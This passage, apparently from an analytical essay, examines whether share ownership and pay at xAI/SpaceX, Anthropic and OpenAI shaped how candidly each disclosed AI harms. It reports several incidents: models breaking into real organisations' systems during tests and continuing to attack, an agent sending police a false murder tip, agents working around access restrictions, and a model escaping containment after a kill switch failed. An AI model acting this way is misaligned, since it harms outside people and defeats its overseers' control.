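The first of the lawsuits that SpaceX lists over these images began nine days later, and two more followed in March, one from the city of Baltimore. The prospectus describes the suits without repeating Musk's denial. It refers to "allegations" that Grok produced explicit images without consent and sexualised content representing children, and SpaceX says it will defend itself vigorously. The company also discloses investigations by regulators and law enforcement in the United States and abroad, including an Irish inquiry into how Grok handled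 Europeans' personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission was separately asking how SpaceX and other companies had checked the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children.

Parts of this disclosure are candid. SpaceX warns that features such as Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including exploitative images made without consent. It thus acknowledges that harm can come from its own product choices as well as from people who misuse the technology. But the passages on Grok omit how many images it made, when managers first learned of the problem and what tests they had run before releasing the features. Those facts would matter most in judging whether the company had been careless.

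In an earlier incident, in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI publicly apologised and blamed a faulty update. The prospectus's risk factor on harmful output covers hallucinations, bias and alleged "data poisoning", but it doesn't describe this incident either. The omission probably hid little from investors, who could easily have found the incident in the news.

xAI's published safety rules were a poor guide to either problem. The company issued a draft *Risk Management Framework* in February 2025 and a full version that August, six weeks after it had released Grok 4. The framework concentrates on help with weapons and cyberattacks and on loss of human control. One of its limits allows a model to be dishonest in up to half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models will lie under pressure. Grok could meet thresholds like these and still produce the images that led to the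 lawsuits.

Musk had a strong financial motive to play down the scandal in January. He owned a large part of xAI, its valuation directly affected his original award, and the merger was less than three weeks away. The merger terms let xAI staff take $75.46 in cash for each share, the same price as in the latest funding round, so the scandal had not visibly reduced what insiders thought the company was worth. But a chief executive on a flat salary would also have wanted to deny that the company's product had made illegal images of children. Musk's denial was carefully limited, and there is no evidence in this episode that his pay produced that wording.

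### What shareholders can do about it

Shareholders have little power to discipline Musk through votes or the board. Holders of the ten-vote shares elect 51 per cent of the board, and only they can remove him as a director, chief executive or chairman. Stock exchange rules normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies that one person controls, and SpaceX plans to use some of the exemptions. Two of the directors who would certify that Musk has met his goals have other ties to him or the company. Ira Ehrenpreis also sits on Tesla's board. Antonio Gracias runs the investment firm Valor, which leases AI hardware to SpaceX under agreements that SpaceX records as $9 billion of debt.

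SpaceX is a Texas company and, like Tesla, requires investors to hold 3 per cent of the shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Investors need the same stake to put most proposals to a shareholder vote.

Different rules cover investors who want compensation for their own losses. They must first go to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases. Federal law gives federal courts exclusive power over claims under Rule 10b-5, the main ban on securities fraud, but SpaceX argues that people who buy its shares waive this. If a court makes a final decision not to send such a claim to Texas, the investor must take it to private arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the company designed the rules to lead to arbitration while looking like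 an ordinary choice of court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) correctly describes arbitration as only the second layer, but an investor could spend years getting through the first.

Wherever an investor's claim is heard, SpaceX's rules forbid class actions, in which one case covers everyone who lost money. Suppose a false statement about Grok costs 100,000 small investors $2,000 each. Their combined loss of $200 million would be enough to attract good lawyers, but no investor would sensibly spend $50,000 on a separate case to recover $2,000. SpaceX warns that the cost of bringing a small claim could exceed what the investor might recover. The ban therefore reduces the expected penalty for a false statement, regardless of who makes it or how they are paid.

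The New York state and city comptrollers and California's public pension fund objected to these rules before the listing, according to Texas Lawbook. The SEC had cleared the way for such rules in September 2025 by concluding that compulsory arbitration does not conflict with federal securities law, National Law Review reports.

The rules may not work as SpaceX intends. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026) expect a court challenge and say the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The law professor Mohsen Manesh, quoted in *Rare Securities Fraud Jury Verdicts Test High-Stakes Strategy*, thinks arbitration would probably be worse for companies than class actions, which filter out weak claims early and settle the rest all at once. His argument is most persuasive for large investors, who can afford to bring their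 own cases. Arbitration would help small investors only if law firms found a cheap way to file thousands of similar claims.

The rules do not bind the SEC or criminal prosecutors. If courts uphold the rules, government enforcement will be the main legal threat to a SpaceX executive who misleads small investors about Grok.

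## Anthropic: equal founder stakes and a stock listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders have no reported pay tied to market-value milestones, and they have promised to give away most of their shares. Trustees with no financial interest in the company can choose most of its board. If the design of leaders' pay can make an AI company more honest, Anthropic is a good place to look for the effect. The company also reported safety incidents while it was preparing to sell more than $80 billion of shares, when its leaders had an obvious reason to keep quiet about them.

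### Seven nearly equal stakes

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4 per cent of the company, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Each founder's total includes 2,185,400 stock options and 639,500 restricted stock units. At the offer price of $83, chief executive Dario Amodei's 241 million shares were worth about $20 billion.

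His yearly pay is small by comparison. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, puts his salary at $1.4 million since July 2026, the same as for his sister Daniela, the company's president. Each of them received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units in February, and another 537,000 units in July. The units vest quarterly over several years after the listing, as long as the Amodeis stay. The filing gives pay figures only for these two, but Anthropic says in it that all the founders receive equal pay.

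At the first day's closing price of about $97, a one per cent rise in the share price added about $233 million to the value of Amodei's stake. Options make up only about one per cent of his holding, so he gains almost nothing from volatility. The research on false accounts found this kind of stake less worrying than one made up mainly of options. The exception was shares that executives could sell freely, and the listing gave the founders a chance to sell. The October filing named all seven founders as sellers but left the number of shares blank. Vesting dates matter much less to them, because the restricted stock that Amodei received in 2026 is worth about one per cent of what he owns.

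Equal stakes could also affect who speaks up about a product's faults. Armstrong and colleagues found that the incentives of the top executives as a group predicted misreporting better than those of the chief executive alone. At most companies, a senior scientist who knows about a product's faults owns far less stock than the chief executive and would lose less by exposing them. At Anthropic, the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Chris Olah, who leads research into the models' inner workings, each have as much at stake as Amodei. They are also rich enough to resign without hardship, which could make them more willing to speak up. Nobody has studied which effect is stronger.

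### What the pledge changes

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding. Gerut estimates the gifts could total between $80 billion and $165 billion. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, about 2 per cent of his original holding, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts set aside for charity. He can still vote those shares.

A pledge to give to charity can make a false statement unprofitable. In the earlier example, the leader gained $100 million by selling everything at the peak and faced an expected penalty of $40 million. If she gives 80 per cent of the gain to charity, she keeps $20 million but still faces the whole penalty, so she loses $20 million on average by lying.

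A founder's pledge to give away most of her wealth reduces her interest in a high share price only if she keeps the pledge and cares less about the charity's money than about her own. If she expects her donations to save thousands of lives, she may want a high share price just as much as a founder who plans to spend the money on herself. The pledge also weakens the usual argument that large owners stay honest because they have the most to lose, since most of what she would lose in a crash would have gone to charity anyway. If Amodei counts only the money he means to keep, a one per cent change in the share price gains or loses him $47 million rather than $233 million.

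The pledge also doesn't reduce the company's own need for money. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If franker disclosures had lowered the offer price by 5 per cent, the sale would have raised about $4 billion less. Even founders who planned to give away every share would have had that reason to reassure investors.

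### Who controls the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two bodies with power over the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders, in which each founder has one vote, has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

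This gives Amodei much less personal power than Musk has at SpaceX. The trustees also gain nothing from an inflated share price, so they should be more willing to appoint directors who will insist on disclosing bad news. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Most of the people in that coalition would own shares, so they might overrule the trust when honesty would cost them money.

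The founders' voting power does not depend on how many shares they own, so they could sell or give away nearly all of them and still control the same votes. They would then have little reason to inflate the share price, but also little money to lose if the company's statements turned out to be false.

### Incidents reported before the listing

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). By then its models had broken into several outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had not noticed, and it searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar event on 21 July (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A later search found a fourth case. In a separate incident, a model doing practice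 tasks on randomly chosen websites sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

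Anthropic was slow to find these incidents and fairly quick to report them. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to call the police. The nine-day delay is harder to excuse, since in July the company had started notifying organisations within three days. The tip did little damage because the website had marked it as spam.

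A wish to protect the share price cannot explain silence about something the company did not know, but it could explain why nobody had looked. Searching millions of records is expensive, and a company that finds nothing has nothing to disclose. Anthropic admitted in July that it could have reviewed its test records more thoroughly. There is no evidence that anyone avoided looking on purpose, but an outsider would have trouble telling deliberate neglect from carelessness.

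Anthropic's first account of the break-ins understated its models' fault. In July it mainly blamed the test setup and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew part of that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it said it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. It also called the incidents serious, and worse than any behaviour in its earlier reports on its models. The correction came less than seven weeks before the public prospectus, when the founders had a strong financial reason to let the milder account stand.

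Anthropic made the false tip public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites. In some cases models submitted forms they should not have, and in others they worked around access restrictions. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" but did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check most of that judgement. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that some of the forms went to the State Department in May and August, and that a White House task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose such behaviour immediately.

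The best evidence of candour is that Anthropic reported incidents that might otherwise have stayed secret. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until the company told them.

But Anthropic was also under pressure to disclose. OpenAI had just published an incident of its own, California has a law on reporting AI incidents, and omitting a required fact from a prospectus can lead to liability. Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. It had no choice about whether another case became public, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test. *An alignment assessment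 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) says this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published it on 23 October, three days before the prospectus.

The planned listing may therefore have made Anthropic more open, even though it also gave the founders more to gain from a high share price. The incident reports did not visibly hurt the founders. Investors paid $83 a share at the listing, up from the equivalent of $58.90 in the spring, although the spring investors bought preferred shares with extra rights.

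### Pacing AI development

While reporting these incidents, Anthropic also argued for slowing AI development. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) calls for the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". In its September report on the break-ins, the company added that slower development would give safety research time to catch up.

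A coordinated slowdown would also restrain Anthropic's rivals, so it would cost shareholders less than slowing down alone. The proposal could be sincere and still suit the company's owners. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Anthropic had said nearly the same in August, so it does not seem to have promised the public a sacrifice and then told investors it would not make it.

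### How frank was the prospectus?

Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure. The company says insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also discloses the four break-ins and says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight.

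The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Meta's had 15,600 words when it went public, and that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400, so comparing Anthropic only with Meta exaggerates how unusual it is. Most of the warnings predate the October incidents, since Reuters had seen a draft with 80 pages of risks by late September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026).

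Amodei had been more specific elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The phrase "could pose" is consistent with that estimate, but also with a chance of one in a million. His September warning about an AI takeover of the internet also included a time frame. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

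Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger in the prospectus. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He also thinks it understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic's August report gives this last point some support. According to the report, in April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and halted most new product features. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was more open about such sacrifices in that defense of its safety record than in the prospectus it used to sell shares.

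A company selling shares has little legal reason to hide a danger, because investors can sue over a risk it left out but hardly ever over one it listed that never happened. The State of AI, a news site, argues that warnings in a prospectus deserve more weight than a company's other statements because the company can be held liable for them. That liability also encourages companies to list everything, so we can't infer much about a company's candour from the length of its risk section.

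This reply does not fully answer Mowshowitz, since his complaint is mostly about emphasis. Companies are punished much more reliably for omitting a risk than for giving it too little emphasis. A company can bury the risk of extinction among warnings about staff turnover and cloud contracts and still be well protected in court. Investors would learn more from an estimate of how likely the main dangers are, or from the results of particular safety tests.

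A week later, in an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic added one specific warning, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Rijo says that meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. "Imminently" is far more specific about timing than most companies would risk in a prospectus, where the legal protection for forecasts does not apply.

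Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus says little about risks to anyone other than investors and proposes a second document for the public, which securities law doesn't require. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, contains an older accusation that Anthropic quietly dropped commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including one to plan for pauses. If true, that would be a more serious failure of candour than a badly balanced list of risks, because people outside the company rely on the policy to predict what it will do.

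### The claim about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. Outsiders can usually check claims about a model once it is on sale, but this claim was the reason few people could try the model.

Anthropic at least behaved as if it believed the claim, though that doesn't show the claim was true. Its security drive in April was partly a response to Mythos, which it thought well-equipped attackers might try to steal. Moving 150 engineers is more convincing than a press release, although the public has only the company's word for what it did and why. By June, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. The short restriction could have been a publicity campaign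 before the launch or, equally, the time the company needed to build the safeguards.

Judging by the summer's incidents, the April announcement may have drawn attention to the wrong danger. In the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, the models, including Mythos 5, used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. They did harm because they kept attacking when they should have stopped, and an announcement about exceptional hacking skill would not have prepared anyone for that.

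### Warnings as advertising

A warning about a model's power can also help sell it. Customers who hear that a model is too good at hacking to release will probably conclude that it is very good at programming. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic, because it sets the company apart from competitors and helps it recruit. The November amendment can be read the same way. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so a warning that this may soon happen is also good news for shareholders.

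Warnings can lose a company money if governments believe them. In June the US government imposed an export control on Anthropic's models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. Fortune (2026) quotes a cloud-computing analyst who saw this as a clear regulatory risk for investors. It is unclear whether the warnings about Mythos contributed to the export control, because Anthropic had been in open conflict with the government since February over military uses of its models, and officials might have acted anyway.

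The advertising theory fits Anthropic's general warnings about superhuman hackers, but not its report that one of its models sent a false murder tip to the police. Few customers would be impressed to learn that a model had ignored signs that it was attacking a real company. If Anthropic discussed danger only to advertise, it would have little reason to publish these embarrassing details. Its incident reports are therefore better evidence of honesty than its statements about human extinction.

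Neither kind of disclosure seemed to deter investors. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Buyers may have taken the warnings as a sign of powerful technology, dismissed them as legal routine, or allowed for them in the price they would pay. Amodei's stake ended the day worth about $3.4 billion more than at the offer price.

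## OpenAI: a chief executive without shares

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and says he owns no shares in it directly. If leaders' shares were the main reason AI companies exaggerate or hide bad news, OpenAI should be noticeably more candid than its rivals. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Altman has large stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and many of his colleagues own OpenAI shares.

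### Who owns OpenAI

*Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI. That exposure comes from an old investment through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. The OpenAI nonprofit's tax return lists his 2023 salary as $76,001.

| Holder | Stake in OpenAI | Value |
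|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | No direct shares | Indirect interest, size unknown |
| Greg Brockman, president | About 3.5% | Nearly $30 billion in May 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, plus rights to more shares | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | About $135 billion at that time |
| Staff and other investors, including Brockman | About 47% in October 2025 | About $235 billion at that time |

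Brockman's figure became public in a trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and now runs a competitor, had sued Altman and Brockman for turning it into a business. Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) describes Brockman's testimony, in which he also said he had invested none of his own money. A one per cent change in OpenAI's value changes his wealth by about $300 million. The same percentage change in Anthropic's value, at its first closing price, would affect each of its founders' wealth by less. Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a 2017 journal entry that read "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The entry suggests Brockman wanted to be rich, as many founders do, but it doesn't show that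 he misled anyone.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) adds that the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a lot of money at stake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its shares at $140.2 billion. A one per cent change in their value is therefore about $1.4 billion, compared with the $41 million the foundation gave away in 2025.

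The foundation's rights to further shares were worth another $26.8 billion. These rights probably reflect a warrant that OpenAI announced in October 2025, which gives the foundation more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The foundation, which oversees OpenAI, therefore appears to hold its own award tied to the company's value. Because the award depends on the price after 15 years, it gives the foundation little reason to welcome a short-lived jump.

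The foundation's directors do not keep this money, but they may still want more of it for good causes. Many of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Partly to address this, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board.

### Altman's outside investments

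Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to a court exhibit described in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). His largest holdings were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, and $633 million in the payments company Stripe. He also held $3.2 million in Cerebras, a chip maker with a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI.

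Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the two companies signed an agreement in 2024. Helion has no revenue, so a promise from OpenAI to buy its electricity could greatly affect what investors will pay for it. If the promise raised Helion's value by 10 per cent, Altman would gain $170 million whether or not he signed the agreement. GeekWire reports that Musk's lawyer also pressed him about negotiating a $200 million data deal with Reddit while he owned a significant stake in that company. Altman said the board was to approve the final terms.

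The value of these investments depends more on OpenAI's spending than on its share price. Altman gains if OpenAI buys more power and chips, and investors will fund more of these purchases if they expect much better AI soon. An optimistic claim about AI timelines could therefore still make him money, although far less than shares would. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7 per cent stake for him. At the 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth about $60 billion, more than 20 times the value of his outside holdings in the court exhibit.

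Plain shares would at least have been easier for outsiders to see. A prospectus has to disclose leaders' shareholdings and many of their dealings with the company, but OpenAI has not published one, and the exhibit became public only because Musk sued. Even OpenAI's directors may not have been fully informed. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal financial interest in the fund.

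### The 2023 dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, then reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors, and his conduct did not require his removal.

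If the summary is accurate, the board was not accusing Altman of misleading the market, so an equity incentive is unlikely to explain whatever he did. Outsiders cannot check the summary. Advisor Perspectives (2026), citing The New Yorker, says that OpenAI did not publish a full investigation and that perhaps nobody wrote one.

*OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports more specific testimony from the trial, a deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. If she is right, he misstated a safety matter privately to a colleague, which could not have affected the share price. A more plausible motive is a wish to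 release the model sooner, which a chief executive can have without owning shares.

Murati now runs a competing AI company. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety review.

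Employees' shares probably helped bring Altman back. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many employees may have signed out of loyalty, or anger at a board that barely explained its decision, but they also had a financial reason to want him back, whether or not he had been candid with the directors.

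### Exit agreements that put vested shares at risk

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also forbade signatories to say that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former AI governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

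The exit agreement gave former employees a much stronger financial reason to stay silent than ordinary employee options, which researchers have linked to fewer whistleblower allegations. Suppose a former employee owned $2 million of shares and knew about a safety incident that would cut the company's value by 3 per cent if it became public. Disclosing it would have reduced the value of her shares by $60,000, but under the exit agreement she could have lost the whole $2 million.

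Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed in 2023, which gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. He may have signed them without noticing the relevant clauses. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for the information, despite federal whistleblower protections. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

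The agreements could have stopped employees from disclosing incidents that investors and regulators had no other way to learn about. Altman had no shares to protect, but OpenAI could use its employees' shares to keep them quiet.

### The Erdős claim

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had also promoted the result, acknowledged that the model had found only published solutions.

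Finding ten forgotten proofs in the literature is useful, but proving ten new theorems is a very different capability. Weil's claim was wrong about what GPT-5 had done but not about where the technology was heading, because AI systems have since solved some Erdős problems that really were open.

Enthusiasm and a wish to impress probably explain Weil's mistake better than pay does. Current and former staff had sold about $6.6 billion of shares earlier that month, too early to gain from the post, so a plan to lift the share price is unlikely. Weil also named a result that mathematicians could check within hours, which suggests he believed it. The correction came quickly because an independent expert kept a public list of the problems, and few claims about unreleased models are checked that way.

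### Pauses in training

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work and told the public why. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

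The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI published an incident report and resumed training and evaluating its most capable models on 1 October.

The second disclosure is good evidence of candour, because it reported that OpenAI had trouble containing a model while the company was trying to raise money. Such a report was poor advertising, unlike a warning about a model's power. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

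The pauses may not have hurt OpenAI much. They were short, and by 10 September, between the two, the company was already selling a product based on its new GPT-6 Astra model. The monitoring may be a greater burden, since The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a 20% computing overhead. OpenAI also had reasons other than honesty to act. Governments were watching closely after the summer's incidents, and the company would have looked far worse if someone else had revealed the September escape.

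Altman's lack of shares does not clearly explain OpenAI's pauses. Brockman's $30 billion stake did not prevent them. Anthropic, whose founders own billions of dollars of stock, argued in August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, but it had frozen changes to its training environments in April and published embarrassing incidents of its own shortly before its listing.

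### The postponed listing

On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Shontell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that he would have "no problem standing up his investors" if he needed to stop AI development.

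A chief executive without shares has less to lose financially by saying this than colleagues who are waiting to sell theirs. But OpenAI had been considering 2027 for almost a year.

| When | What the press reported |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sarah Friar, the finance chief, was aiming for a 2027 listing |
| June 2026 | OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation |
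| August 2026 | Friar told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner |
| September 2026 | Altman ruled out 2026 and gave safety as the reason |
| December 2026 | OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027 |

In *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, Stan (2026) lists three successive explanations for the same date: valuation, readiness and safety. Stan notes that the change in explanation does not make the last one untrue. Altman also had another reason, since he said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about being chief executive of a public company (Fortune, 2025).

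The June explanation suggests that a leader who owns no shares can still care about their price. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, citing the New York Times, says Altman called any lower valuation a "nonstarter". The latest funding round had valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. At that price, raising another $50 billion would give new investors 6.4 per cent of the company, compared with 4.8 per cent at $1 trillion. The foundation, the staff and earlier investors would keep the difference. Altman would gain almost nothing, except perhaps the prestige of running a trillion-dollar company.

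Valuation was probably less of an obstacle by September, when OpenAI was seeking a valuation of well over $1 trillion from private investors, which makes the safety explanation somewhat more believable. But OpenAI could also raise money from those investors without a listing, so the delay may have seemed to have little downside at the time. Altman's conditions for going ahead, that the business and society be ready, are too vague for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI has met them.

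Postponing the listing protects OpenAI from quarterly pressure, but it also delays the prospectus, and until that is published executives can choose which figures to release. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September that annualised revenue had grown by 20 per cent from June to July. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the same measure was stuck at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, 20 per cent below the company's hopes. The measure includes a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year. Friar's figure may have been correct, but investors could learn little from one month of strong growth about revenue over the following four months.

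OpenAI already faces the pressure before its listing. It has reportedly told staff to focus on raising revenue in the short term, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

### Pressures that remain without shares

The inequality in the first section implies that even a small penalty should deter a leader without shares from lying for money. Yet former directors and colleagues have accused Altman of misleading them. He told Vanity Fair that power "would be closer to true" than money as his motive, and that he wanted to leave a mark. His power and legacy depend on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals, so caring about them could encourage the same bold claims that owning shares does. He would also lose less money than a founder with shares if a lie came out, although he could still lose his job and reputation.

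OpenAI's need for capital gives any chief executive a reason to reassure investors. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If losses continued at that rate, the $20 billion it was trying to raise by December would cover them for about four and a half months.

The wealth of Altman's colleagues also matters, as the research on false accounts would suggest. At OpenAI, people with shares run the tests, write the announcements and manage the finances. Altman also learned in November 2023 that his job could depend on their support, so he has reason to protect the value of their shares even though he has none.

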